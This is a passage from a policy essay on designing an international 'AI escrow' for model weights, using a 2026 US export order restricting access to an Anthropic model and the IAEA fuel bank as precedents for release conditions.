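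The company may also be unable to keep its promise. The June order threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A company that expects such orders may refuse to deposit a model under broad conditions, or may deposit only one it no longer cares about.

The recipient can answer that the 18 days are known only in hindsight. News Times quotes the order as applying "until further notice". The four members of Congress had to ask who could restore access, by what criteria and when. A foreign tax office would have known even less. On the tenth day, the office would have had to decide whether to rebuild its systems on another model without knowing that access to the first would return on the nineteenth.

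The danger continued after 1 July. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to DW. Chatham House reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days. A recipient with that experience will want release conditions broad enough to cover measures nobody has thought of yet.

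A state offered an AI escrow will also want to keep its alternatives. Eight members of the IAEA's Board voted against Russia's nuclear fuel reserve in 2009. A year later, nobody voted against the fuel bank now in Kazakhstan, whose founding document said that states need not give up the right to produce their own fuel, according to Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. That promise helped, as did changes in the Board's membership and American lobbying. A state offered an AI escrow would probably ask for a similar promise that it could go on developing its own models.

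The recipient is more convincing on how to define the loss, and the supplier on how quickly the weights should leave the agent. The first condition could therefore work in two stages. After 14 lost days, the agent would run the model on its own machines and let the tax office use it remotely. This stage would need no objection period because the agent could switch the model off again. The tax office could request the weights themselves only after 30 lost days.

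The first stage would have begun on 27 June 2026 and ended when the service returned, and the tax office would never have held the weights. But the agent would need expensive hardware on standby and some way to run the company's safeguards. The June order also treated remote access as an export, so even the first stage would require the supplier state to have given permission in advance and not withdrawn it.
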